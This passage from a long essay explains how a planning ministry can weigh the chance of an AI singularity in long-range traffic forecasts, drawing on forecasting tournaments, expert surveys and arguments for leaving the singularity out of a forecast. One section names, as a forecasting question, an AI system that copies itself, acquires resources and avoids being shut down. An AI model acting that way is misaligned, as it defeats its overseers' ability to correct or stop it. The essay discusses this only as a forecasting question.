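People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match the truth, and both groups did better than people with no reason to be accurate. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. The experiment is good evidence that the reward makes people try, but weak evidence about accuracy over decades, because the questions concerned events less than four weeks away, for which anyone could look up recent figures.

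A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce that number. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but some 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. They also judged a strict three-week stay-at-home order to be the most effective single measure. Several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, though the orders in those studies were often looser.

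Each forecaster's answer can be written as

answer = truth + shared error + personal error

Reciprocal scoring penalises personal errors because they make the two teams' forecasts differ. It does not penalise an error that both teams share, so both can score perfectly while being badly wrong. Shared errors could be much larger for a singularity than for a pandemic, because forecasters have no earlier case to correct them, as they do with epidemics, and mostly know the same few arguments.

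Even so, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use the method more widely, for example to judge which questions are most revealing and which explanations most insightful. They argue that even modest gains in information, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, would save a very large number of lives in expectation.

### A tournament that settled little

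The largest attempt to collect careful judgments of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. The median superforecaster's figures were 0.38 and 2.13 per cent.

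*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly settle the argument either. The superforecasters put the chance of surviving AI until then at 99.62 per cent and the experts put it at 97 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03.

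The organisers hoped to use people's accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. By 2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's accuracy on them with their estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate.

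Near-term skill may still be relevant despite this result, because luck strongly affects anyone's score on 38 questions. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation between forecasters, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.1, and with 169 people chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08. Many of the questions were also easy to get right by expecting little change, and individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Experts came closer than superforecasters on four AI benchmarks where both groups had expected too little progress, but those results share a cause and are weak evidence about extinction. For now, the ministry can't choose between the two camps by their scores.

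The follow-up supports using the median of a group's forecasts. The participants' combined forecasts were better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth.

### Near-term questions that would change a distant answer

If the ministry can't wait for the outcome, it can look for an earlier event that would change its estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for finding such events and tries it on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as the world's population falling below 5,000.

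1. Ask an expert for the probability of the distant event.
2. Ask which events by about 2030, each at least 10 per cent likely, would change that probability most. Then repeat the question for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, supposing that the earlier events have happened.
3. Rewrite the best suggestions as questions with a clear test for yes or no.
4. Ask forecasters how likely a yes is, and what probability they would give the distant event after a yes. The probability after a no follows from these figures and the original estimate.
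5. Calculate how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average, and rank the questions.

The last step uses the average surprise that a forecaster can expect from an event with probability p, measured in bits:

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The value of an answer is H today minus the average H after the answer. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. A near-term question has a 20 per cent chance of being answered yes, which would lower that estimate to 6.2 per cent. A no would raise it to 29.7 per cent.

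| Situation | Chance of this answer | Probability of catastrophe | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | – | 25% | 0.811 |
| After a yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| After a no | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 |

The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769 bits. The answer therefore reduces the person's uncertainty by 0.042 bits on average, about 5 per cent of the 0.811 bits they would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

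A dramatic warning sign can be worth much less. Suppose a yes would make the same person certain of catastrophe, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The sign's value is about 0.002 bits, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the maximum. The ministry should react if it sees such a sign, but it will almost certainly watch for years and learn nearly nothing.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated how informative the questions were. The best question, on whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response, scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum on average. The next best, at 3.6 per cent, was whether by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from doing things like using their money, voting or moving around. The best of ten popular AI questions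 from public forecasting sites scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because people wrote the popular questions out of their own interest, not as clues to extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, and one strong opinion helped put the question about money and voting near the top. For every question, at least one person thought the answer would tell them little or nothing. Forecasters may also not change their minds as they said they would, which researchers can check when the 2030 questions resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with the question about 2100.

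A forecaster can rarely learn much from one answer, so it makes sense to follow several. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to develop clusters of questions that give early indications of which imagined future is emerging. As with Vinge's symptoms, though, the values of questions that share a cause don't simply add up. Even a perfect tree only identifies what would change a forecaster's mind, and the forecaster could still be wrong about what the event means.

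### How much of the disagreement the near term explains

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure to study why thoughtful people disagree about AI. They brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI to consider whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before looking for near-term questions whose answers might narrow their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

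At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates mentioned how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring.

The best question they found for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite camps, learning the answer would narrow the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 per cent. The participants and organisers considered around 250 ideas, so they seem unlikely to have overlooked an obvious question that would explain most of the gap. A less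 obvious one may still exist, since they studied only a few in depth.

The two camps largely agreed on some long-range questions. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of thought, with a median forecast of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause some severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being. They disagreed mainly about when these harms would come. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

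That difference matters more to the ministry than the difference over extinction, because the first date falls within its thirty-year outlook and the second is four centuries beyond it. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Near-term evidence can't easily settle a dispute between those starting points.

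Structured disagreement of this kind rewards people for understanding their opponents, and it can show them that they disagree about something other than what they thought. It can't measure how divided experts are in general. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, and recruited many of the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be because peers notice new evidence, or because members of each camp follow one another.

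### What the experts' dates are evidence of

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that does better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, expected it to happen in 2050. The institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

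The 2050 date applies only if agreement comes before 2100, so it does not mean that "experts expect AGI by 2050". Someone who held both median views would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would reach 50 per cent some years later. Asking about agreement among panelists makes the question easier to settle, but the answer then depends on who sits on the panel. AGI of this kind is also not the same as a singularity, since machines could do all that office work without driving technical progress beyond human control or understanding.

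The figures are good evidence of what informed people believed in the spring of 2026, and the typical expert, at 80 per cent, was far from certain. They are much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. In the older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, people often placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 2050 was 24 years ahead of this survey. If experts tend to give such dates whether or not AGI is near, their answers should barely change the ministry's estimate. The institute itself thinks the median expert underestimates progress, which would make the date too late.

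Small probabilities can also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower. These answers are incompatible, so many respondents probably had no definite number in mind before they were asked.

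Researchers disagree about whether to collect such numbers. Karger, the institute's research director, points out in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. Publishing figures from experts and accurate forecasters lets others say where they disagree, even if both groups turn out to be wrong.

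CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* objects that a single probability hides ignorance. It imagines a die with a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen. The probability of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six if all the unseen faces have stars. CSET considers ignorance the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk and recommends methods that report both the lower and upper figures. So although Karger's argument is a good reason to ask for numbers, the answers should not be reduced to one. A ministry that quotes the 40 per cent should also report who gave the underlying figures, exactly what they were asked, and that other careful forecasters put AI's takeover of human affairs in 2450.

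## Weigh the reasons for leaving the singularity out

A ministry that has seen such figures may well prefer to leave the singularity out of its outlook, as many forecasters do. They give five main reasons: nobody has shown skill at forecasting that far ahead, feedback comes too late to correct mistakes, the event is too improbable, today's decisions matter most for the nearer years, and a forecast that included a singularity would be too wide to use or too strange to believe.

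A forecaster can leave the singularity out by making no predictions about the years after it, such as traffic figures, or by ignoring its probability and planning as if it could not happen. A good reason for not predicting what follows a singularity may be a bad reason for ignoring its probability. A family can't say where it would be living a year after its house burned down, but it still considers the chance of a fire when it decides whether to buy insurance.

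### Limits that forecasters state, and limits they don't

Some forecasters say what they exclude. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted American income per person from 1870 to 2024, with several possible paths to 2050. One path showed a benign singularity, in which machines end scarcity, and another showed a singularity that ends in human extinction. They wrote that they saw little evidence for giving either path much weight. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu looked no more than ten years ahead in his analysis of AI and said he was sceptical of longer forecasts about its effect on research.

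The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like electricity and other powerful technologies, whose effects spread slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that their account stops at a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after it.

Other forecasts exclude the singularity without mentioning it. In *Underrating the Mid-Range*, Treder (2008) listed what he expected by the end of the century, including lifelike virtual worlds, made-to-order plants and animals, and advanced nanotechnology, but not machines more intelligent than people. Official projections can have the same gap. The United Nations projects population to 2100 and derives its ranges from past changes in births and deaths. The trustees of the American Social Security system project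 its finances for 75 years and assume that productivity will eventually grow at a constant rate. Ranges drawn from the past can't include the effects of an event with no precedent, even if the accompanying text discusses AI. If the ministry takes the number of drivers from one such projection and their incomes from another, its traffic outlook will unintentionally exclude a singularity.

Readers of a forecast that doesn't mention a singularity can't tell whether the forecaster thought it impossible, thought it unlikely or never thought about it. If the forecaster says they left it out, readers can at least add their own estimate of its probability.

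### Nobody has shown skill that far ahead

In his Communications of the ACM article, Peter Denning gives the most familiar reason for stopping early. Most long-range predictions are wrong, and people who trust them may act on them. Someone asked for a prediction should therefore often answer, "I don't know."

One of Denning's examples dates from 1892, when the American Press Association asked 74 prominent authors, industrialists, politicians and others to describe the world of 1992. They expected people to travel mainly by railway and pneumatic tube, governments to shrink and commerce to end war. None of them foresaw television or the computer. Denning also mentions predictions that were right about the event but wrong about the date. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT expected shared computing services, much like today's cloud, to be common by the 1980s, which was about 30 years too early.

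These examples are a good reason not to publish detailed pictures of the distant future, but they don't justify giving any event a probability of zero. A railway planner in 1892 would have been better off hearing that something might replace the train within a century, and that nobody could say what. Ruling an event out is also a bold forecast, and nobody has shown skill at making it. Theodore Modis, a critic of the singularity who expects technological growth to level off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini report that it is now about 92 per cent in the United States and still rising. One failure is little evidence about his general ability, but it shows that forecasts of a slowdown can also be wrong.

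People who disagree about advanced AI often disagree about how far ahead to look. Fisher and Severini call this one of three basic questions in the dispute, along with whether machines can be intelligent at all and whether technical progress will keep speeding up. Some sceptics, including Modis, accept long-range forecasting but prefer a different curve. Others, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, or that nearer questions should come first. At the other extreme, the inventor Ray Kurzweil looks back as far as the Big Bang for a pattern to extend into the future.

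Fisher and Severini hold that science can't prove any of the answers right. That goes a little too far, because where enough old forecasts exist, people can measure how quickly forecasting skill declines, as Tetlock did for borders and nuclear weapons. But their claim is fair for the singularity itself, which has no such record.

Forecasters also lose skill sooner on some subjects than on others. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's technical abilities are easier to predict than its effects on society, and say nobody knows what its social effects will be three to five years from now. They found the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario remarkably accurate, but he conceded to one of them that his predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. If this pattern is general, the ministry should limit some of its forecasts to five years, whether or not a singularity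 is possible in year 25.

People also disagree about whether forecasters could become much better. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained teams with simple software are already close to the limit for political events, because the remaining errors come from chance. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people would have said the same of professional pundits in 1980 and of individual superforecasters in 2010, and would have been wrong both times. This is a good reason not to treat today's limit as permanent. But the gains it describes were mostly on questions about the next year or so, and they don't show that anyone will soon forecast well thirty years ahead.

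### Feedback comes too late

A forecaster who predicts a singularity in 2056 may have to wait thirty years to learn from the result. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that effort spent on prediction will be misdirected unless people become much better at measuring the present, because nobody has a way to settle the predictions. They think people might not recognize AGI even after somebody had built it.

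This reason would also justify leaving out almost every long-range forecast, including the ministry's ordinary traffic outlook. An engineer who designs a bridge to survive a flood expected once in a thousand years won't live to learn whether her estimate was right. She still accounts for the flood by working from a century or so of river levels, checking what she can and adding a margin for error.

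Both sides of the AI debate have proposed something similar. *AI 2027* made its predictions concrete so that people could judge years later who had been right. Narayanan and Kapoor want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform particular fields. They consider this level of capability necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. If they have set the level correctly, the absence of a warning would also be useful, because it would mean that those effects had not yet begun.

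Slow feedback is a reason to trust any probability less and to spend more effort on measurement. It doesn't favour zero over other low probabilities, since nobody can quickly check a forecast of zero either.

### The event is too improbable to matter

A forecaster can sensibly leave out events that are unlikely enough, as traffic forecasts leave out meteorites. Wynne and Derr treat the singularity in much the same way, and they have a long record to support them. American income per person has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, and the arrival of electricity, the car engine and the computer. Wynne and Derr think a reasonable scenario is that AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade.

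This record is less reassuring than it looks. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year would have had about a one-in-five chance of not happening in those 154 years, and would have a 23 per cent chance of happening by 2050. For most of the 154 years, nobody had a machine that could have started a singularity, so the absence of one then is even weaker evidence about the coming years.

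A small probability can also have a large effect on an average. If the extra 0.3 points went entirely into incomes, Americans in 2050 would be about 3 per cent richer than on the old trend. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a singularity makes them ten times richer. That chance raises their expected income by 9 per cent, three times as much as the scenario Wynne and Derr prefer, although it hardly changes the median. Someone can therefore ignore it only if they want just the most likely path and don't have to weigh gains and losses across all outcomes.

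Giving the singularity little weight also doesn't explain why Wynne and Derr chose 0.3 points. That is the lowest figure in a range by Goldman Sachs economists that goes up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. On the same assumptions, the median would make Americans about 16 per cent richer than the old trend by 2050, and the top figure would make them 34 per cent richer. After removing an extreme case, a forecaster should check that the remaining range is wide enough.

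Research on innovation gives a better argument for a low probability. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which suggests that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If so, the world must double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace. But machines that could do research might easily supply that effort.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different argument in their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which AI Futures Project quotes at length. They call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle much. They class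 a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative, and argue that nobody can give AI risks a well-founded probability because there are no similar past cases or precise models.

AI Futures Project takes this as advice to policymakers not to focus on speculative risks, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't say so explicitly. The group replies that forecasts of nuclear war are not well founded either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent. That weakens the contrast, but the asteroid example is a better answer. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though its true risk might have been zero. If research can show whether a risk is real, that is a reason to do the research.

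AI Futures Project also compares people who dismiss speculative risks with those who played down the coronavirus in early March 2020, whom the economist Tyler Cowen called "base-raters". They distrusted the steep curves because the world usually changes slowly. Cowen noted that such reasoning is often more reliable than experts' judgment, and AI Futures Project concedes that some scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, prove unfounded.

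But people can be right most of the time and still lose heavily. Suppose the ministry faces 100 scares, each with a 3 per cent chance of causing a £1 billion loss, and can prevent any loss by spending £10 million on each scare in advance. If it ignored them all, it would be right about 97 times and lose about £3 billion. If it prepared for them all, it would seem to have wasted its money about 97 times, but would spend only £1 billion.

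### Today's decisions matter most for the nearer years

Treder called one to five years the short term and 50 to 100 years the long term, and said people neglected the period from five to 20 years ahead. He thought that period would probably determine whether the rest of the century brought abundance, war or ecological collapse, and that people should therefore start making decisions about it at once.

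The middle range can easily include a singularity. When Treder wrote, it ran from 2013 to 2028, within the period when Vinge expected superhuman intelligence. For a ministry in 2026, it runs from 2031 to 2046, which includes 2045, the median date at which the concerned forecasters in Rosenberg's study expected AI to displace humans. Treder also valued the middle range for its effect on the rest of the century, so his argument can't justify ignoring what comes later.

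Forecasters who choose the right years to study must still decide what to study in them. Treder urged companies, charities and governments to examine general-purpose molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build almost anything molecule by molecule, but eighteen years later nobody has built such a machine.

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the nearer future is that they reject the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. They therefore expect to see the next stage coming in time to prepare for it. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. A reviewer for the legal scholarship site Jotwell takes them to mean that laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature.

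Their argument depends on change being slow. They expect it to be slow even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of change depends on the fastest adopters. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for detecting sepsis, but the project cites a study that found 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

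Both examples matter to the ministry, because its own institutions may change slowly while drivers change their habits within months. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A planner who agrees with them should therefore consider a second, very different scenario instead of slightly widening the range around the first.

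Even a distant event can justify some spending now. AI Futures Project gives the example of antibiotics, which doctors prescribed too freely for decades and which now fail against some bacteria. It accepts that later risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but still gives them some weight. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a £100 million loss in thirty years is equivalent to about £41 million today. If the loss has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the ministry could reasonably spend up to about £4 million now to prevent it.

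### The forecast would be too wide, or nobody would believe it

A forecast that includes a singularity can cover such a wide range of outcomes that it is almost useless to the reader. Wynne and Derr's paths for 2050 range from zero income to an income far above any historical trend. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, and they think this makes the estimates useless for weighing costs and benefits.

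People who do forecast the singularity have the same problem. When Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027*, he recalled that he had meant to continue his 2021 scenario to AGI and beyond, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. *AI 2027* continues past the point where AI surpasses people, though it calls predicting what happens then an impossible task, like predicting how a third world war would go. It bases the years up to 2026 largely on straight-line trends, and warns that uncertainty increases sharply after that, when AI begins to speed up AI research. It expects machines to advance during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, but says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

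Such ranges are a good reason not to combine everything in one figure, but the ministry can give the figures separately. A ferry passenger, for example, can plan around a crossing of two to three hours and a 5 per cent chance of cancellation. A single range of arrival times that allowed for cancellation would not help them.

The fear that readers won't believe such a forecast has some basis. Wynne and Derr had labelled the singularity lines hypothetical and given them little weight, but Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, still called them "fan fiction" and complained that there was no model behind them, not even a spreadsheet. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, was more surprised than scornful, and remarked how rarely a central bank models human extinction.

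Two reactions can't show how most readers would respond, but Richey's complaint is reasonable. The chart showed the singularity as a line that a researcher drew by hand, with no probability that readers could usefully question. Wynne and Derr might have lost less credibility by leaving out the line and giving the 2 per cent chance by 2050, because readers could then have asked where the number came from.

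Readers may also believe a forecast too readily. Fisher and Severini warn that states and companies that consider AGI inevitable will race to build it first, and so help to bring it about. This is a good reason not to call the event inevitable, but a forecaster who gives it a 10 per cent chance is telling readers that it probably won't happen.

### Objections to staying silent

Some critics think leaving the singularity out of a forecast does harm even when the forecaster has good reasons for it. Bostrom objected that if the future were totally unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to steer it, because they couldn't tell whether their efforts would improve the result.

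This objection shows what we would lose if the future were totally unpredictable, but it doesn't show that the future is predictable. Someone choosing between two untested drugs may have no reason to prefer either. The objection does expose an inconsistency if the ministry's colleague says that nobody can know anything about the later world and also urges the ministry to steer towards a good outcome. The colleague has to give up one of these positions.

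Hanson and Sandberg complained that the word "unknowable" ends inquiry. Sandberg compared it to religious believers saying that something is God's will. Hanson added that many of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers in turn. It is hard to measure how many people the word has discouraged, but Forethought's work and *AI 2027* show that it hasn't stopped everyone.

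Fisher and Severini describe a similar problem in universities, where scholars have long been indifferent to very long-range questions about technology, partly because the methods for studying them are weak. Other people have therefore developed their own methods and vocabulary without the criticism that comes with academic publication. Those methods are weak too, which gives scholars another reason to stay away. Forecasters risk making the same mistake if they study only questions they can score quickly. They may become very good at predicting next year's benchmark results but learn little about what worries the people who consult them.

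The choice of horizon can also change the question. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that people should instead ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A planner can fairly answer that the question about 2035 is more useful, but that answer is less convincing when planning a bridge that should last until 2126.

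The futurist David Wood accepts that the outcome of a singularity is practically impossible to foresee, but still considers the matter urgent. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he imagines a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but everyone knows the explosion will be devastating. People can also be sure of anguished discussion on social media, but not of how legislators would respond.

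Wood is right that an event can be urgent even if its details are unpredictable. But people know what a nuclear bomb does because they have seen others explode, and nobody has seen a singularity. Wood himself says it could turn out very well or very badly.

He also quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1873 described points on a watershed where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys a traveller goes down. Wood concludes that people should act before events pass beyond their control. That follows only if they know which outcome they want and how to bring it about. If they don't, the urgent task is to find out, and leaving the singularity out of the discussion won't help with that either.

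Critics have asked Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2035 or 2045. The two reply that such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect a sudden transformation, and that they are concrete where they think they can be. Much will also depend on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing institutions to adapt quickly to unforeseen effects.

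This is a good reason to leave out details, but not to leave out a probability. AI Futures Project says it couldn't get them to name a date by which they thought transformative AI had any particular chance of arriving. Resilience costs money too, and a ministry can't easily decide how much to spend on it without knowing whether the chance of upheaval is 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

### What each reason permits

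| Reason | Does it justify silence about content? | Does it justify ignoring the probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown skill that far ahead | Yes, for any quantity whose forecasts no longer beat a baseline | No, because zero is also a forecast |
| Feedback comes too late | For fine detail, but not for statements with interim checks | No, because nobody can quickly check a zero either |
| The event is too improbable | Yes, if the probability really is low enough | Yes, if no defensible probability would change the decision |
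| Today's decisions matter most for the nearer years | Yes, when the decision has only near-term effects | Only for decisions whose effects end early or that are cheap to reverse |
| The forecast would be too wide, or nobody would believe it | Yes | No, because a forecaster can state the probability separately |

A forecaster who wants to ignore the probability of a singularity therefore has to claim that it wouldn't change a particular decision. The ministry can check this by asking whether it would decide differently given the highest probability that a well-informed person could defend. It probably wouldn't change its decision about resurfacing the approach road next summer, because the new surface will pay for itself within a few years. The bridge will take decades to repay its cost, so there the ministry needs to state a probability, even if it doesn't predict what traffic would be like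 after a singularity.

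## Write a forecast that stops short, and plan for the rest

If a ministry can't predict traffic after a singularity but shouldn't ignore the chance of one, it can publish a forecast that assumes no singularity and make a separate plan in case one happens. It can write the forecast in five steps.

1. Choose the end date.
2. Define the excluded event so that an outsider could tell whether it had happened.
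3. State the probability of that event by the end date.
4. Forecast traffic on the condition that the event does not happen.
5. Name signposts, observable events that would make the ministry revise the forecast.

The forecast can end earlier than the plan. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) write that analysts who rely on prediction often stop where their accuracy runs out, but a long-term plan has to reach as far as today's actions can influence events. The bridge may stand until 2126. If the ministry's own forecasts lose their skill after 15 years, it can publish detailed figures to 2041 and a simple continuation of past growth to 2056, when the bridge should have repaid its cost. The ministry should tell readers where the method changes.

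Defining the excluded event takes more care. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI requires a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals, is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must agree before 2100 that such a system exists. But a footnote in the institute's article describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of tasks. That is a different standard, and two readers could disagree about whether a system had met it.

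Changing the definition of the event being forecast can also move the date by decades. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and researchers checked, compares two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

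The ministry could exclude from its forecast the case in which, before the end of 2056, most members of a named panel agree that AI systems working without human direction produce most new technology. It should also name a substitute judge, because the panel may not exist in thirty years. It shouldn't define the excluded event by its effect on traffic. If it excluded "any upheaval large enough to change travel", it could excuse every wrong forecast by pointing to an upheaval.

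The published forecast might then read: "If no singularity, as defined here, happens before the end of 2056, there is a 90 per cent chance that 25,000 to 45,000 vehicles a day will cross the bridge that year. The ministry puts the chance of a singularity by then at 24 per cent and does not forecast traffic after one."

The forecast also depends on which design the ministry chooses. A wide bridge may attract drivers who would otherwise take the train, so the ministry should give separate figures for each design. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome.

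### What the exclusion costs

Leaving out a singularity matters little in a short forecast but may make a long one badly wrong. If the chance of a singularity is 2 per cent each year, the chance of one within n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for five years and 45 per cent for thirty.

The cost shows up in the ministry's 90 per cent range. That range should contain the true figure nine times out of ten if no singularity happens. Let q be the probability of a singularity, and let c be the unknown chance that traffic would still fall inside the range after one. The range's true coverage, meaning the chance that it contains the outcome when singularities count too, is

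coverage = 0.9 × (1 − q) + c × q

With q at 30 per cent, coverage is 63 per cent if a singularity would always push traffic out of the range (c = 0) and 93 per cent if it never would (c = 1). At a constant 2 per cent a year, the limits are as follows.

| Years ahead | Chance of a singularity | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 81% | 91% |
| 15 | 26% | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 45% | 49% | 95% |

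A reader who takes the ranges at face value could be up to nine points too confident in the five-year range and up to 41 points too confident in the thirty-year range.

Widening the range may not fix this. If q is above 10 per cent and a singularity would always push traffic outside the range, coverage would fall short of 90 per cent even if the range contained every outcome without a singularity. The honest course is for the ministry to publish q next to the range and let readers work out the limits.

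### The expert panel's figures

The institute's 2026 panel can be used for a first estimate of q. Its median answers implied a chance of about 40 per cent that AGI would exist by 2050. The experts also gave chances of 25 per cent by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065, again on the condition that most panelists agree before 2100. Multiplying these by the 80 per cent chance of agreement gives 20 and 60 per cent, and a straight line from 2050 to 2065 gives about 48 per cent by 2056. If AGI would invalidate the traffic forecast, a 90 per cent range for 2056 would actually contain the outcome between 47 and 95 per cent of the time.

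But multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 30, 80 and 90 per cent. In the same order, they put the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50, 10 and 90 per cent. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent, yet the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 15, 8 and 81 per cent, with a median of 15. Multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median would avoid this, but the ministry has only the medians, so it should treat 48 per cent as rough.

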